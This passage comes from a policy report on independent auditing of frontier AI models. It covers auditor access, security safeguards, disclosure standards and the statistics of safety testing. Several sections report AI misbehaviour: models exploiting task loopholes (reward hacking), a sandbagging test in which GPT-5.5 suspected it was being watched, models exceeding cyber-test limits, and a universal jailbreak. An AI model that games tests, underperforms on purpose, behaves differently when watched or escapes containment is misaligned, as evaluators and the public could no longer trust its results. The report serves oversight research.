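Internal records and interviews can reveal what no test of the model would, such as an unpublished result, an ignored warning, or a release that nobody signed off, but the developer may leave something out. METR caught a large omission at OpenAI by comparing a random sample of message-board posts with the transcripts it had received. Brundage and colleagues recommend sampling logs in a similar way and comparing a company's public documents with its private ones.

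They also think auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. For example, an auditor who couldn't see the test logs would tell readers not to assume the tests went well. This would be particularly useful in Illinois, where the law has no procedure for settling disputes over access.

Access to the model's weights (its parameters) allows the deepest tests. With it, a verifier can train the model further, as an attacker might after stealing it, or study its internal activity for signs that it is hiding an ability. The weights are also the most valuable thing a thief could take, but the verifier doesn't necessarily need a copy and could run many of these tests on the developer's machines.

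### Letting auditors in without letting secrets out

Developers have real security reasons to limit evaluators' access, though they sometimes use security as an excuse. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe developers who restrict access because they fear leaks, leaving evaluators without the information they need to do their work. Their report, for the British defense think tank RUSI, draws on discussions with 39 experts, including some from AI companies. Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in its findings.

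Hurel and colleagues present a matrix of six types of access, from ordinary queries to model internals and computing infrastructure, and seven security risks. The risks include theft of the model, tampering, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. They rate how severe each risk is for each type of access and propose measures to reduce it, assigning each measure to the developer, the evaluator or both.

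These measures follow familiar principles of computer security. Evaluators should get only the access a test needs, for only as long as they need it, and everyone should plan as if an attacker had already broken in. A shared matrix could also make refusals of access easier to challenge, because a developer that wouldn't let an evaluator see a model's internals would have to say which risk it feared and why the usual precautions weren't enough.

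The matrix came out in May 2026, before the AI Security Institute and OpenAI disclosed that models had gone beyond the limits of cyber tests, and it has no separate category for a model that breaks out of the evaluator's systems. Precautions against thieves may not contain a capable model, so evaluators need to protect against both theft and escape.

Brundage and colleagues borrow other arrangements from mergers, in which companies have to inspect each other's secrets before they agree to combine. One is a "clean team", whose members can read confidential material but stay out of decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. An AI developer could show its training methods to two auditors who don't work with its rivals. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, as METR did, or on monitored laptops provided by the developer.

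The verifier also has to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model to answer them safely. One solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip where the developer's model can answer the verifier's questions without either side seeing the other's secrets. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, though Brundage and colleagues report that the trials had covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

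Trade secrets are harder to handle when a verifier wants to repeat the developer's own test. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), this may require a nearly identical model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. Exact replication may be impossible if the methods reveal company secrets or depend on equipment that the developer can't share securely.

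The Frontier Model Forum also describes a methodology review, in which an outsider examines the design of a test without running it. This exposes fewer secrets and works best while the developer can still change the design. But the reviewer can't catch coding errors or problems that appear only when the test runs. The developer shouldn't decide which secrets are too sensitive to share for replication. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent mediators quickly settle disputes over what to share.

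### What makes a result checkable

Even a verifier with excellent access can produce a report that nobody else can check. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this problem in response to the companies' promises to give evaluators access. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends what outside evaluators should disclose, starting with the claim they are testing.

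The right harness depends on the claim being verified. To compare two models fairly, an evaluator should give both the same tasks and budget, with either the same tools or a standard set. To find out how dangerous one model could be, the evaluator should use the best tools a capable user would have, even if those tools suit only that model.

An invented report on bioweapon filters shows the level of detail that a reader would need:

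| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The filters stop people with no biology training from getting a usable protocol for any of ten listed pathogens |
| Exact system | The version released on May 4, at its highest reasoning setting, with all filters on |
| Harness and budget | Web search and memory, with up to 50 messages and 2 million tokens per attempt |
| Elicitation | Three specialists spent two weeks developing attacks and could read the model's chain of thought |
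| Test items | 300 requests that virologists wrote for this test and never published |
| Result and uncertainty | No usable protocol in 300 attempts, which still allows a failure rate of about 1% |
| Validity checks | Reviewers read 60 transcripts for scoring errors and signs that the model recognized the test |
| Limits | English only, with no attempt to remove the safeguards by further training |

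The token budget can greatly affect the result. When the AI Security Institute raised the budget for a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI recommends calling such a result a lower bound, since a bigger budget might produce a higher score. It also wants evaluators to report the expected cost of a success where they can. If an attack works once in 100 tries and each try costs $2, an attacker can expect to pay about $200 per success, so a 1% success rate may not be reassuring.

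Evaluators also have to check that the model really did the task. METR estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting loopholes, and excluding those cut the estimate to about 6 hours. A model can also look weaker than it is if it refuses a task or if the task is impossible, as many in ExploitGym apparently were.

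A report that followed the playbook would still be incomplete. OpenAI says it hasn't resolved how outsiders should test what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, and the attack on Hugging Face was largely a problem of tendencies. The playbook's list of items to disclose also omits statistical uncertainty, which can be large even after hundreds of tests.

### How many clean tests are enough?

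Suppose a filter fails on a fraction *p* of dangerous requests. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be zero, but the evaluator can't rule out a rate as high as 0.99% (the 95% upper confidence bound). If people sent the model a million dangerous requests a year, a 1% failure rate would let through 10,000 of them.

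To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 tests with no failures. One failure would raise the number to about 47,000. An audit with only 300 tests would have a 97% chance of missing a problem this rare.

Unlike automated tests, experiments with people can't reach these numbers. If 30 novices tried to make a harmless stand-in for a pathogen with a model's help and all failed, the true success rate could still be almost 10%.

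The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, and they often aren't. An evaluator might get 30,000 tests by writing 30 questions and rewording each 1,000 times. A model that handles one version safely will probably handle most of the others safely. A standard formula for grouped samples divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of versions of each question and *r* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 30,000 tests provide about as much information as 300 independent ones.

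A bigger problem is that attackers look for a request that works and then reuse it, rather than choosing requests at random. The AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single pattern that got past the safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. A filter could pass 30,000 ordinary tests and still fail almost every time against such a pattern. The sampling calculation is therefore most useful for accidental failures. For deliberate attacks, the testers' skill and the time they spent trying matter more.

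### When the model recognizes the test

More tests reduce random error, but they don't help if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Such a model could behave well in all 30,000 tests and badly in ordinary use.

OpenAI describes a 2026 evaluation in which Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately answer questions badly. Apollo's scenario made clear to the model that high scores might lead developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost all the questions correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control samples.

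The model may have answered honestly because it is honest, or because it suspected that Apollo was testing its honesty. The 52% figure could also be too low, because a model might recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Verifiers can make tests more realistic, study the model's internal activity, or compare its test behavior with records of real use. These methods require better access than a public interface provides. None of them yet supports a guarantee, which is one reason the AI Security Institute declined to certify models as safe.

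### Good evidence about the wrong thing

A verifier could do all of this well and still examine the wrong risk. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, O'Shaughnessy reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology has set out eight factors that outside assessment needs to be effective. The assurance levels describe how confident an auditor can be, but the Center has a broader concern that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

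For example, a level 3 audit of bioweapon filters might not test whether a model treats job applicants fairly. The Center has warned that industry proposals focus mostly on catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Brundage and colleagues partly address this concern by including a model's ordinary mistakes and social harms such as addiction to AI. The American laws on frontier models are narrower. A narrow scope may be sensible for a specialist audit, but a company shouldn't present a clean result as proof that its model is safe in every respect.

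Miranda Bogen, who directs the Center's AI Governance Lab, also argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a developer could apparently receive an excellent report from its verifier and reject every recommendation.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators from several organizations to work inside each company. It also calls for each organization to have full editorial control, and for openness about the evaluators' access and terms. METR's investigation was fairly open about its access and terms, but OpenAI could redact nonpublic information. The letter would let evaluators accept payment as long as it doesn't depend on their findings, a condition that the evidence from Gujarat suggests is a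 weak protection.

Using several organizations is especially useful because the methods are so uncertain. The signatories want evaluators to be free to explain where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. If two groups reach different conclusions from the same access, readers can see how much depends on judgment, which a single agreed report could hide.

### Which standards exist

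In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that technical standards for testing frontier capabilities did not yet exist. Since then, the European standards body ETSI has published a formal specification, ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). As the title suggests, it is about AI systems in general. The documents closer to frontier testing are mostly guidance or drafts:

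| Subject | Document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous auditing of AI systems | ETSI specification | Published in January 2026 |
| Reports on chemical and biological benchmarks | STREAM checklist | Voluntary, published in 2025 |
| Reports on outside tests of capabilities and safeguards | OpenAI playbook | Company guidance from May 2026 |
| Evaluators' qualifications and independence in the EU | European Commission scoring system | Draft |
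| Qualifications of independent verification organizations in California | State criteria | Due by May 1, 2027 |

None of these is a formal standard for testing a frontier model for catastrophic risk. Someone would also have to check that verifiers follow whatever standards emerge. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one body to accredit and fund evaluators. Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation program, along with a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. The nonprofit's standards would need government approval.

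### Would standards be out of date before anyone used them?

Krywko reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them, which is a good reason not to write particular tests into law. A standard that fixed the budget for cyber tests at 10 million tokens would already be badly out of date. Many older tests were also designed for chatbots that answer one question at a time, so they reveal little about an agent that can use tools for hours.

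The objection is much weaker against reporting standards. Whatever models can do in 2028, readers will still need to know which version the evaluator tested and with what budget, and 300 tests without a failure will still be consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 1%. A standard could remain useful as models improve by requiring evaluators to keep raising the budget until performance levels off, or to state that performance was still rising when they stopped.

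Tests can change without making old results useless. When METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup. Readers could then distinguish improvements in the models from changes in the measurement. But retesting costs money, and evaluators can do it only if developers keep older models available.

Audit conclusions can go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one is no longer true. Auditors might review a company's management once or twice a year, and again after a major release or a serious incident. Software would monitor faster changes, such as a different filter setting. If an auditor had approved Anthropic's bioweapon filters on the assumption that they were on for every account, that approval would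 have lapsed once the software found contractors using a model without them.
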